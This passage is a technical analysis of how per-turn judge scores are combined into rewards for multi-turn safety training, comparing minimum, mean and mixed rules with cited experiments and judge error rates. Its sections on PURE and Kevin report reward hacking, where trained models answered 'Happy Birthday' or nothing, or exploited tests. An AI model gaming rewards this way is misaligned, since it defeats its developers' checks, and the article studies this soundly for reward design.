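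Averages of the worst turns can replace the minimum in the mix:

R = λ × (average of the worst k) + (1−λ) × mean

Replacing the minimum with the mean of the k lowest scores gives another ordered weighted average. With k = 2 and λ = 0.5, the two lowest of five scores have a weight of 0.35 each, and the others have 0.1 each. B gets 0.72 and ranks just above A. A ranks first only if λ exceeds about 0.58, compared with 0.22 when the mix uses the minimum.

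### Weights that depend on the turn

All the rules so far ignore the order of the scores. A developer who knows that certain turns matter more, such as the turn in which an agent confirms a payment, can give them larger weights in advance. The weights can also come from the training data.

TAD-Align, the method in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives extra weight to turns on which the model behaves inconsistently. It samples eight rollouts and calculates the variance of the safety scores at each turn. It multiplies this variance by exp(−average safety score) to get U_t, which is highest for turns that are both inconsistent and unsafe. Each turn's weight is proportional to exp(U_t). The reward is the weighted sum of safety scores plus a tenth of the helpfulness scores.

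These weights are the same for every rollout in the group, whereas the mix gives extra weight to the worst turn in each rollout. Shared weights make sense if turn three, for example, poses the same problem in every rollout. If the conversations have diverged by then, the variance at turn three may reflect different questions rather than an inconsistent model.

The formula depends heavily on the scale of the scores, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that the method is robust to the way a judge assigns them. With scores between 0 and 1, U_t can't exceed about 0.16, so the most important turn counts at most 17% more than the least important one. If A and B were the only two rollouts, B's safety reward would be 0.836, almost the same as its plain average of 0.84. On a scale from −3 to 3, a turn on which half the rollouts score −3 and half score 3 has a U_t of 9, and it counts about 8,000 times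 as much as a turn on which all rollouts get the same score.

If every rollout is equally unsafe at a turn, the variance is zero, so the turn gets the lowest possible weight. The exponential factor can't change this, because it multiplies zero. This matters little in group-relative training, because equal scores at a turn cancel out of the advantages whatever their weight.

### When one success is enough

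For some tasks, the highest score is the right reward. If an agent tries five ways to repair a program and the fourth works, the three failed attempts may not matter. Engineers score "eventually" requirements by the maximum over time for the same reason. The maximum gives B a reward of 1 and A only 0.7.

This assumes that failed attempts are harmless. An agent that deletes a user's files on its second attempt hasn't done well just because the fourth succeeds. The method that Mehdipour and colleagues start from can handle this by scoring safety and progress separately. It takes the minimum safety score over time and the maximum progress score over time, and uses the lower of the two as the reward. If the worst safety score is 0.2 and the best progress score is 1, the reward is 0.2.

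The maximum, like the minimum, depends on only one turn, and mixing it with the mean likewise lets every turn affect the reward. Asadi and Littman include such a mix among the rules they compare. With equal weights, it gives B a reward of 0.92.

### One bad turn or three

Rules that penalize the first failed turn equally can penalize later failures very differently. Suppose all five turns in a conversation start with perfect scores, and then the scores drop to 0.2 one at a time.

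The minimum falls by 0.8 after the first failure and doesn't change after that. The weighted soft minimum at τ = 0.1 behaves almost identically, and the maximum stays the same through all three failures. None of these rules is useful for distinguishing one bad turn from three.

The mean falls by 0.16 with each failure. The mix at λ = 0.5 falls by 0.48 for the first failure and 0.08 for each of the next two. The logarithmic soft minimum at τ = 0.1 falls by 0.64, 0.07 and 0.04, so it deducts less for later failures than the mix does, even though it spreads its gradient over all the low turns. The product falls by 0.8, 0.16 and 0.03.

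The worst-two average falls by 0.4 for each of the first two failures and doesn't fall for the third. To count three failures equally, a developer could average the worst three turns, which deducts 0.27 for each failure. Mixed with the mean at λ = 0.5, this rule deducts 0.21 for each of the first three failures and 0.08 for each one after that. But the first failure's deduction is less than half of that in the original mix. B gets 0.79 and ranks above A, and no value of λ can reverse this, because B's worst three turns already average 0.73.

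## What do experiments with other rules show?

Researchers have trained models with only a few of these rules, mostly on mathematics, computer code and image editing. Cheng and colleagues make the most detailed case for the minimum. They tested PURE, their method based on the weighted soft minimum from the previous section, against the usual practice in reinforcement learning of adding up the scores.

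### Why the sum failed

Usually, each step gets credit for its own score plus all later scores. Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, and used it to score the steps of three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In the most important runs, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The paper shows one wrong answer from training in detail. Three of its nine steps are "thinking" steps, which plan the solution, and the other six carry it out. Negative scores mark mistakes.

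| Step | Content | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinking | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | thinking | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | thinking | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | solving, wrong | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | solving, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | solving, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
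| 9 | solving, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including the two that were right. After enough such updates, the model learned to think without solving. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps about which identities might help and never put in a number.

The sum also has no fixed range. Ten good steps can give ten times the reward of one, so the model can raise its reward by writing more steps that the judge scores highly.

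Both runs that used the sum collapsed at training step 25, although one of them also used verified answers for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, their average score on five math benchmarks was around 30, down from 39.5 before training.

### Paying steps up to the worst one

The last column of the table shows what Cheng and colleagues call min-form credit assignment. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its credit, and every later step gets no credit. They reason that the earlier steps led the model to the worst one, while the later steps can't change the minimum.

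The implementation multiplies each score by its soft-minimum weight and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged, so it still sums the results. At a low temperature, this comes very close to the exact rule. At the higher temperature in the paper's example, all nine steps get negative credit, and the largest penalty (−0.32) falls on step 5, the first mistake.

The rule is less sensible for good answers. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The first two get 0.6 each, and the last two get 0, although both scored higher than the second. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from all four values. Mixing in the average would give the last two steps some credit.

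Runs with the minimum were stable for more than 200 steps. The paper gives these averages over the five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

- 39.5 before training;
- 48.3 with verified final answers only;
- 49.3 with step scores only, combined by the minimum;
- 53.3 with step scores, plus verified answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems.

On one of the benchmarks, the runs with step scores also matched the accuracy of the run with verified answers in about 30% as many training steps.

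The differences among the last three results are weaker than they look. The five scores behind the reported average of 49.3 average 48.3, so step scores alone only tied with verified answers. The combined run's lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it solved nine more than the run with verified answers. On the other four benchmarks, the combined run averages 46.0 and the run with verified answers 45.3. All of these figures also come from the best checkpoint saved during training. The collapse of the sum is a much larger effect and is the main finding of these experiments.

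PURE compares the minimum with the sum, so it doesn't test the minimum against the mean, and neither explanation for the collapse applies directly to the mean. The sum and the mean would rank answers identically if all answers had the same number of steps. But answers differ in length, and an extra good step always raises the sum, while it raises the mean only if it scores above the average so far. The mean also stays within the range of the scores. And if the mean is the reward for a whole trajectory, as in the mix, all steps in an answer share one advantage, so training doesn't make the thinking steps more likely and the solving steps less likely within the same answer.

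An experiment with the temperature τ comes closest to testing the mix. As τ grows, the weighted soft minimum approaches the plain mean. On the more general model Qwen2.5-7B, a τ of 0.1 gave an average of 45.6, while 0.01 (almost exactly the minimum) and 1 (much closer to the mean) both gave 42.8. This would suggest that a rule between the two extremes works better, but the scores for τ = 0.1 may not belong in this comparison, because all five are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for a different run, which used no verified answers.

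### How models gamed the minimum

Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In the run that used only step scores, the process reward model's scores were still rising at training step 270, while the share of correct final answers fell sharply. The model being trained had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores steps from left to right, with no information about whether more will follow, so it gave these answers high scores. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on step scores alone.

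They also found models that wrote a whole solution as one very long step. The judge treats a blank line as the end of a step, and the models had learned not to write blank lines. The cause was an early version of the baseline, an estimate of normal performance that the algorithm subtracts from the rewards. This version penalised answers with more steps even when their totals were equal. Computing the baseline per token fixed the problem.

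The empty answers, by contrast, are partly caused by the minimum itself, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. If the model in the table had stopped after its three thinking steps, the minimum would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70, the mean 0.90 instead of 0.28, and the sum 2.71 instead of 2.54. All three rules score the unfinished answer above the wrong one, and the minimum does so by the widest margin. Min-form credit stopped training from favouring thinking over solving within an answer, but a model that happens to produce very short answers still gets a high reward for them.

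Verified answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to keep training stable in the main experiment, because an empty answer never matches the correct one. For conversations without a correct answer, a developer would need some other check that the model did what the user asked.

Cheng and colleagues saw a different failure when they doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that did use verified answers. Around training step 361, the model produced long, repetitive answers that ended correctly, and the checker accepted them. Training collapsed within five updates. Repeating a correct step doesn't change the minimum and barely changes the mean, so neither part of the mix would discourage repetition unless the judge scores it lower.

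### An early comparison of minimum and mean

In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train OPT-1.3B, a small model even then, combining step scores by the minimum, the mean, the product or the maximum. They tested the models on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems.

Using the minimum or the average of the step scores as the reward made the model worse than before reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the maximum gave the best result, raising accuracy by a third in relative terms, and the product also helped. On MATH, every rule based on step scores lowered accuracy, and only a reward for the whole solution raised it.

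These experiments don't establish that the maximum is the right rule for mathematics. The model was so weak that it solved only 0.5% to 2.6% of the problems in some additional runs with the product. The judge had only 300 million parameters. The runs differed in batch size and learning rate as well as in the aggregator. Pan and colleagues also capped rewards at 0.7, which removes differences between solutions that score above the cap. The cap affects the product least and the maximum most, since one high-scoring step is enough for the maximum to reach it.

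Only their general conclusion still holds, which is that the choice of aggregator can decide whether training helps or hurts. Their results give no reason to prefer either the minimum or the mean, because both failed.

### When the goal makes a poor reward

Two later experiments suggest that an aggregator that matches the goal can be the wrong choice for training. The matching aggregator is the maximum when one success is enough and the minimum when every turn has to succeed.

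In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The model writes a kernel, gets feedback on its performance and tries again, for a fixed number of turns. A kernel scores 0 if it gives wrong results, and otherwise scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version.

Only the best kernel matters in the end, and that is what the tests measured. Rewarding each turn by its own score alone would discourage a failed first attempt that leads to a fast kernel later. Baronio and colleagues therefore also gave each turn credit for later scores, reduced by a discount factor for every turn of delay. They tried both the sum and the maximum of these discounted scores.

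Suppose the first kernel is wrong and scores 0, the second is correct at half the standard speed and scores 0.8, and the third is correct at 1.1 times the standard speed and scores 1.4. With a discount factor of 0.4, the sum gives the first attempt 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.4 = 0.54. With a factor of 0.8, the maximum gives it 0.64 × 1.4 = 0.90. The minimum is unsuitable for this task because it would give the first attempt 0.

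The sum with a factor of 0.4 improved most over eight turns of testing, while the maximum with a factor of 0.8 did better when the model had fewer turns. Baronio and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. They used the sum for their final model, whose best kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed, up from 0.53 before training.

The sum worked here, although it had ruined training for Cheng and colleagues, probably because of two differences. The number of turns was fixed, so the model couldn't increase the sum by adding turns. The scores also came mostly from running the code, which is harder to exploit than a learned judge, although the model did find ways to exploit the tests and the researchers had to add rules against them.

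Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MT-EditFlow*, studied the opposite kind of goal. Their model edits a picture in three turns, such as removing a sheep and then changing the colour of a horse, and one failed edit spoils the sequence. They compared three rewards for following the instructions:

- 1 if all three edits succeed, and 0 otherwise;
- the average of three pass-or-fail scores;
- the average of three scores from 1 to 5.

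When scores are 0 or 1, the all-turns rule is identical to the minimum. The first two rewards are therefore the mix at λ = 1 and λ = 0, so they give the cleanest comparison of minimum and mean among these training experiments. The average did better than the all-turns reward, which gave the worst results. The average of scores from 1 to 5 gave the best results, but it also changed the scoring scale.

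Huang and colleagues blame sparse rewards for this result. If the algorithm samples G sequences of K turns and each turn succeeds with probability p, the expected number of fully successful sequences is G·p^K. With 16 samples and a 60% success rate per turn, this is 3.5 for three turns, 1.2 for five and 0.1 for ten. With ten turns, most groups of 16 contain no fully successful sequence, so only the average of the per-turn scores gives the model anything to learn from.

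At three turns, though, sparsity doesn't seem severe enough to explain everything. If all prompts were equally hard, only about 2% of groups would contain no success at these rates. Harder prompts would raise that share, but judge errors may also contribute. If the judge wrongly fails one good edit in ten, the all-turns reward is wrong for 27% of perfect sequences, while the average of the turns drops by only a tenth of a point per sequence. Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies such errors. A single success among 16 sequences gets an advantage of about +3.9, even if the judge passed it by mistake.

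These results are evidence against a λ of 1 with pass-or-fail scores. They are weaker evidence about the minimum of finer scores, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. On a scale from 1 to 5, the minimum can still distinguish a sequence whose worst edit was mediocre from one whose worst edit failed completely. Huang and colleagues also didn't test a mix. With pass-or-fail scores and λ = 0.5, sequences with zero, one, two and three successes would get 0, 0.17, 0.33 and 1. The mix would give some credit for partial success and much more for a flawless sequence.

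Training on the average score also improved results on the stricter goal of succeeding on every turn. For one base model, the instruction-following score after three turns rose from 16.6 to 22.9. A higher chance of success on each turn makes three successes in a row more likely, so a model can improve its worst turns without any explicit reward for them.

Another finding by Huang and colleagues could apply to the mix. Their model received one reward for following instructions and another for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Computing an advantage for each reward and adding the advantages worked better than adding the rewards and computing a single advantage. The better method puts both signals on the same scale before combining them. Minimums usually vary more than averages (twice as much in the four-conversation example from the first section), so at λ = 0.5 the minimum can dominate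 the comparison. Standardising each part separately would prevent this, but it would also bring back the drawbacks of dividing by the spread.

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N selection is a much cheaper way to compare aggregators, because every rule can choose from the same answers and step scores.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of this kind covered here, with 11 judges. It compares three rules, which are the product of the step scores, their minimum, and the last step's score alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each problem. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks for the seven judges whose training labels are easiest to classify.

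| Judge | What its training labels measured | Last score | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | correctness of the step, marked by people | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | forecasts, kept only where a language model agreed about the error | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | same as above | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | forecast of final success | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
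| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | forecast of final success | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | forecast of final success | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | forecast of final success | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |

For comparison, taking the most common of the eight answers gave 66.2, and a perfect selector would have reached 74.7. The choice of rule usually changes the result by one or two points, less than the difference between a poor judge and a good one.

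The comparison leaves out the mean. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked general language models to mark each step as right or wrong, then chose the answer with the highest share of right steps, which is the mean of the marks. This scored 65.3 and 65.5 with two different models, slightly below choosing the most common answer. They didn't apply the minimum to the same marks, so the test doesn't show which rule is better.

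### What a score means

Zhang and colleagues give a reason why no single rule suits every judge. Some judges estimate whether the current step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. The second kind is trained on labels from Monte Carlo estimation, an automated method in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step. The label depends on how many completions reach the right answer.

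If each score measures whether its own step is correct, the product or the minimum makes sense, because one wrong step can invalidate the solution. When the scores are forecasts of the final outcome instead, the last one is based on the most information, because each forecast takes into account everything written so far. Multiplying forecasts counts the same information repeatedly, and the minimum uses the lowest forecast even if later steps resolved the doubt behind it.

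Suppose a judge gives one solution the scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, and another 0.6 four times. If the scores forecast whether the solution will end up right, the first solution started on a hard problem, found a way to solve it and now has a 95% chance of being right. Ranking by the last score correctly puts it first, while ranking by the minimum or, narrowly, by the product puts the second solution first. If the scores instead measure whether each step is correct, the first solution begins with a step that is probably wrong, which lowers its minimum but doesn't affect its last score.

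The evidence for this explanation is mixed. It fits the judge trained on human labels, which did best with the minimum, and the two judges whose forecasts had been filtered using a language model's estimates of where the errors were. It also fits one of the four judges trained on forecasts, but not the other three, for which the last score wasn't the best rule. Much of the mismatch comes from MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions on which the last score did badly. Without those questions, the last score would be the best rule for two of those three judges, though for one of them by less than 0.1 points.

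The results fit less well when a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote the answers. The last score didn't beat both other rules for any of the 11 judges, and the product came first or tied for first for nine of them. On three Chinese benchmarks with answers from the smaller model, the minimum was best for seven judges. Two of those seven were trained on forecasts and had done best, or nearly best, with another rule on the English benchmarks.

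Part of the reason may be that the rules often use the same number. For four of the judges, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of answers. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that these judges mostly assess the final answer, even though they were designed to assess each step. In such cases the minimum and the last score are equal, so comparing them can't show which rule works better.

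The distinction still matters for the mix, whatever its exact effect on these benchmarks. Instead of rating each reply, a judge might estimate after every turn how likely the conversation is to end well for the user. If the model misunderstands a question in turn two and clears it up in turn three, the estimate drops and then recovers. The minimum would still reflect the drop, and even the mean would include the outdated low estimate. For scores of this kind, the developer should use the last one instead of the mix.

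In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the minimum with the mean and the last score. They built a judge for 14 subjects, from law to chemistry, and tested it on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with up to 128 generated answers per question. The minimum gave better results overall, both when they chose the single best answer and when they let the answers vote, with each vote weighted by its score. They show this comparison only as a graph. With the minimum and 16 answers per question, weighted voting reached 61.2%, compared with 57.2% for an unweighted vote.

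The result fits the explanation from Zhang and colleagues, because this judge learned from labels that measured correctness. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to find the first bad step in each training solution and discarded everything after it, so the judge never learned to score steps that follow a mistake. This puts the average at a disadvantage because it counts those later scores in full, while the minimum needs only one low score at the mistake. A judge that had learned to score replies after a failure might narrow the gap between the two.

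### From selection to training

A good rule for selection can be a poor one for training, even with the same judge. Selection only requires that the top-ranked answer be good. In the image-editing example, with a 60% chance of success per turn, 98% of groups of 16 contain at least one sequence with three good edits. If the judge made no mistakes, the all-turns rule would always rank such a sequence first. In training, the model also has to learn from the other sequences, and the all-turns rule scores a sequence with two good edits no higher than one with none.

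Selection also doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. For example, the product and the geometric mean pick the same winner among answers of equal length, but as rewards they lead to different advantages. A selection test can therefore show that a rule ranks answers badly, but not whether the rule's rewards are well spaced for learning.

The most important difference between selection and training is that in selection the answers don't change in response to the rule. With their soft minimum, the process reward model of Cheng and colleagues picked a correct answer from 1,024 candidates on 62.6% of MATH problems, compared with 57.4% for choosing the most common answer. In training, the same judge and nearly the same rule later rewarded a model for writing "Happy Birthday". Ordinary models almost never give that answer to a mathematics problem, so a selection test would not reveal the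 weakness. Training reveals it because the model is pushed toward whatever answers score well.

Selection tests on mathematics also score a rule only by the final answer, and models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A strict judge or aggregator scores lower for rejecting those solutions. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a judge trained on human labels was much better at finding mistakes than one trained on forecasts (56.5 against 40.1 on an error-finding test), yet it selected slightly fewer correct answers (64.9% against 65.9%). If one harmful reply matters however well the conversation ends, the test would have to count harmful replies instead.

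A developer can still use selection as a quick first check, by choosing conversations from a fixed set once by the minimum and once by the mean, and having people read the chosen conversations in full. If readers find the ones chosen by the minimum worse, the judge's low scores are probably unreliable, and a reward that gives them extra weight would train the model on the judge's errors.

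## How should the weight be chosen?

A developer can get a first estimate of λ by asking people which of two conversations is better.

### Asking people to compare conversations

The developer can ask a person to compare two conversations, one uneven and one with replies of equal quality throughout, and make the even one better or worse until the person can't choose between them. The two should then have the same reward, so the developer can set their rewards equal and solve for λ.

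Conversation B, with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, has a reward of 0.84 − 0.64λ. If someone judges it exactly as good as a conversation with five replies scored 0.6, then 0.84 − 0.64λ = 0.6, so λ = 0.375. The person should compare the transcripts without seeing the scores, because otherwise their answers may reflect an opinion about the numbers.

The developer should ask about several kinds of failure, because one answer isn't enough to tell whether the formula fits. The answers in this table are invented.

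| Uneven conversation | Judged equal to five replies at | λ that fits this answer | Reward at λ = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four replies at 1, one at 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.125 | 0.80 |
| Four replies at 1, one at 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Three replies at 1, two at 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

No single λ fits all three answers, and their average, 0.36, hides two separate problems. One is that a second reply at 0.2 lowers this person's rating of the conversation by 0.2, but lowers the mix by only 0.1 at λ = 0.375. An ordered weighted average that gives the worst turn a weight of 0.5, the second-worst 0.25 and the others 1/12 each would fit both conversations that contain a 0.2.

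The person is also more forgiving of the reply at 0.6 than its score implies. No set of sorted weights can fix this, because every set deducts in proportion to the points lost. The developer would have to change the score scale.

Conversations of perfectly even quality are rare, but ordinary pairs also work if one conversation has the higher average and the other has the higher minimum. If someone prefers the higher minimum in a pair with a switching point of 0.2 and the higher average in a pair with a switching point of 0.4, their λ is between 0.2 and 0.4. With many pairs, the developer can choose the λ that matches the most answers and report how many it doesn't match.

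Language models could answer these questions more cheaply, but their choices are least stable when two conversations are about equally good, and those comparisons are the most informative. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict, and a majority vote needed 11 repetitions to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. One model favoured the answer shown first on 21 of the 29 questions.

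This was a small study of older models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found inconsistent preferences, and reports that deeper reasoning and rubrics that the judge writes itself reduce the inconsistency. A developer who uses a model should at least vary the order, repeat each question and compare some of the answers with people's.

### The effective weight

Setting λ to 0.5 doesn't give the minimum and the average equal influence on training. Only differences within a group matter, so whichever term varies more has more influence. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives the variance of a similar mix of two rewards. For the minimum–mean mix, it is

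Var(R) = λ²Var(m) + (1−λ)²Var(r̄) + 2λ(1−λ)Cov(m, r̄)

The last term, the covariance, measures how far the minimum and the average rise and fall together.

In the group of four ten-turn conversations from the first section, the minimums have a variance of 0.1, the averages have a variance of 0.025, and their covariance is −0.005. At λ = 0.5, the minimum contributes 0.025 to the variance of the reward, the average contributes 0.00625, and the covariance term contributes −0.0025. If the covariance term is split equally between the minimum and the average, the minimum accounts for 83% of the variance. They would have equal influence at λ = 1/3.

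Conversation length also affects these shares. If all turn scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution and λ = 0.5, the minimum accounts for about 62% of the variance with five turns, 69% with ten and 85% with fifty. If every conversation in a group contains a 0, the minimum's share is zero. A developer can record the share during training with almost no extra compute.

Several methods even out the rewards' contributions. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward within the group before adding them, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) reweights rewards according to their variance. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also adjusts for the dependence between rewards, which matters here because the minimum and the mean are computed from the same scores.

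For the mix, though, equal influence isn't necessarily desirable. Suppose the developer standardises the minimum and the mean within the four-conversation group and combines them at λ = 0.5. Conversation A, which has one harmful reply, and conversation C, which has ten replies at 0.6, then both get an advantage of 0, whereas the ordinary mix at λ = 0.5 ranks C above A. Standardising also makes the ranking of two conversations depend on which others are in their group. It therefore seems better to keep the ordinary mix and adjust λ if the minimum's share is too high or too low.

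A weight's influence can also change during training. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), changing the weights of a main and a secondary reward affected when the secondary one took over, but not the final outcome. GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains part of this, because it cancels the weights in groups with only two reward levels, just as it cancels λ. The minimum and the mean conflict less than those rewards did, but the result is still a reason to compare values of λ at the end of training as well as early on.

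### Stretching the score scale

An estimate of λ applies only to the judge and rubric that produced the scores, because the switching point depends on how the judge spaces them. Changing the gaps between scores without reordering the replies can change which conversation has the higher average, but not which has the higher minimum. Suppose a new judge gives 0.9 to every reply that used to get 0.7 and leaves scores of 0.2 and 1 unchanged. Conversation A, whose five replies all scored 0.7, now averages 0.9 to B's 0.84, and since A also has the higher minimum, it ranks first at every λ.

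*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that discards the size of rewards and uses only their order within a group. It does this because developers train reward models on comparisons, so only the order is trustworthy. This doesn't solve the problem for the mix, because the mean has already added up the unreliable differences before GOPO ranks the conversations.

A developer can instead decide how much each step on the scale should count. *ODRPO* (2026) splits a graded score into thresholds, such as "at least 3 out of 5", and weights each one separately. Its weights depend on how the scores are distributed, but a developer could set them from people's answers about mild and severe failures.

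Another difficulty is that when scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 1, small fluctuations can determine which turn is the lowest. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times. Even the most consistent ones departed from their own most common rating about a quarter of the time, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

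### When the lowest score is a mistake

Random judging errors lower the expected minimum, as in the earlier example of five replies that deserve 0.7. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum score of equally good replies is on average about 1.16σ too low for five turns and 1.54σ too low for ten.

This bias is larger for even conversations, where any of the replies could end up lowest, so it does not fully cancel within a group. With σ = 0.1, A's expected minimum falls from 0.7 to 0.58, while B's stays close to 0.2 because its other replies are far better. If the errors average zero on every turn, the λ at which A overtakes B rises from 0.22 to 0.27. Noise therefore weakens the preference for evenness that the minimum was meant to provide.

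Occasional large errors are worse. If a judge wrongly scores 2% of good replies as 0, about 18% of flawless ten-turn conversations will contain at least one false zero. At λ = 0.5, one false zero lowers the reward for such a conversation from 1 to 0.45. If 1% of replies really are failures and the judge catches them all, only about a third of its zeros are correct, and this fraction falls as the model improves.

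Some judges raise false alarms much more often than this. In a check of 500 replies for *SARSteer* (2025), the judge flagged 43 of the 314 that people considered safe, or 14%, and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. At that false-alarm rate, 77% of flawless ten-turn conversations would have at least one reply flagged. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked Claude Sonnet 3.5 on one set of responses and found 112 false alarms and 2 misses. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge configurations on conversations with AI companions. They flagged from 3% to 90% of the harmless conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9% and GPT-5.4 at 26%. These tests focus on sensitive material, so the rates may be lower in ordinary chats.

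Judges can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies this problem in agents that handle multi-turn transactions. It cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Claude detected far fewer real errors than people did, even with several judgments combined.

Adversarial conversations seem especially hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Hu and colleagues train on such conversations. Their evaluation judge did agree with people on 89% of pass-or-fail decisions across 200 dialogues, close to the 91% agreement among people, but it evaluated only the finished models. The training rewards came from a separate prompted model with a different rubric.

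Evidence on random noise in judges' scores is mixed. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges often gave different scores when they rated the same text again. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), three rounds of scoring multi-turn dialogues gave almost the same safety and helpfulness results for most models. But those results summarise many dialogues, so individual errors can cancel out. Errors in a minimum don't cancel out this way because it depends on a single score.

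The table compares remedies for false alarms in a ten-turn conversation where the judge wrongly zeroes 2% of good replies.

| Method | Chance of a false alarm in ten turns | Reward after a single 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mix at λ = 0.5 | 18% | 0.45 |
| Mix at λ = 0.2 | 18% | 0.72 |
| Worst-two average in place of the minimum, λ = 0.5 | 18% | 0.70 |
| Majority of three judgments per turn, λ = 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.45 |

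Lowering λ or averaging the two worst scores reduces the penalty for a false alarm, but it reduces the penalty for a single real failure by the same amount. Of these methods, only repeated judging makes a score of 0 more likely to reflect a real failure. It also reduces small errors, because averaging four independent scores halves σ.

The 1.2% figure applies only if the errors in the three judgments are independent. If the judge always misreads the same 1% of good replies, nearly 10% of conversations would still contain a false alarm, however many times the scoring was repeated. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) averages three scores per response but measures agreement with people separately, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Adding a judge from a different developer may help more than scoring again with the same one.

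Judging each turn three times also triples the judging work. Rechecking only the lowest-scoring turn adds just one judgment per conversation. This can catch the false alarms that matter most, but not failures the judge missed.

Huang and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason before scoring image edits made its scores more accurate but also more variable, and that it improved training. They averaged the turn scores, so some of the extra noise could cancel out. The noise might do more harm with a minimum.

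### Safety and usefulness in one score

Combining scores for several qualities into one turn score before taking the minimum can hide an unsafe reply. With equal weights, a reply with a safety score of 0 and a usefulness score of 1 gets 0.5, the same as a safe but useless reply.

At λ = 0.5, training can treat a conversation with a completely unsafe reply as equal to a safe but rather unhelpful one. In one five-turn conversation, every reply has a usefulness of 1 and a safety of 1, except the last, which has a safety of 0. The merged scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, so the reward is 0.7. In another, every reply has a safety of 1 and a usefulness of 0.4. The merged scores are all 0.7, so the reward is also 0.7.

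Hu and colleagues avoid part of this problem through their training rubric, which scores safety and usefulness from 1 to 10. A reply that scores 4 or less for safety must get 1 for usefulness, so a harmful reply can't earn points for being useful. The rubric sets no such limit on faithfulness, a third score for whether the reply describes the image accurately. If all three scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, a fully harmful but accurate reply would get 0.33.

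The filter for their earlier training data set one threshold for the lowest safety score and another for the average helpfulness score. This applies the minimum to safety, where one failure can ruin a conversation, and the average to helpfulness, where good turns can reasonably make up for bad ones. A dialogue with one unhelpful reply can still pass if the other replies raise the average enough, although the paper claims that the filter removes dialogues with unhelpful content at any point.

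A reward can follow the same pattern:

R = λ × (lowest safety) + (1−λ) × (average usefulness)

At λ = 0.5, the conversation with the unsafe reply gets 0.5 and the safe one gets 0.7. However, a second unsafe reply no longer lowers the reward. Adding the average safety score as a third term would correct this, but it would also require choosing another weight.

When a reward combines several qualities, the developer also has to consider how reliable each score is. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate responses against ten safety rules. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread over the scale, the less accurately they identified the response that people preferred. On one dataset, the correlation between evenness and accuracy was −0.96. *ENCORE* therefore gives less weight to rules with evenly spread ratings. This is another reason to check effective weights,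 because scores that vary widely can dominate a reward even if they measure safety poorly.

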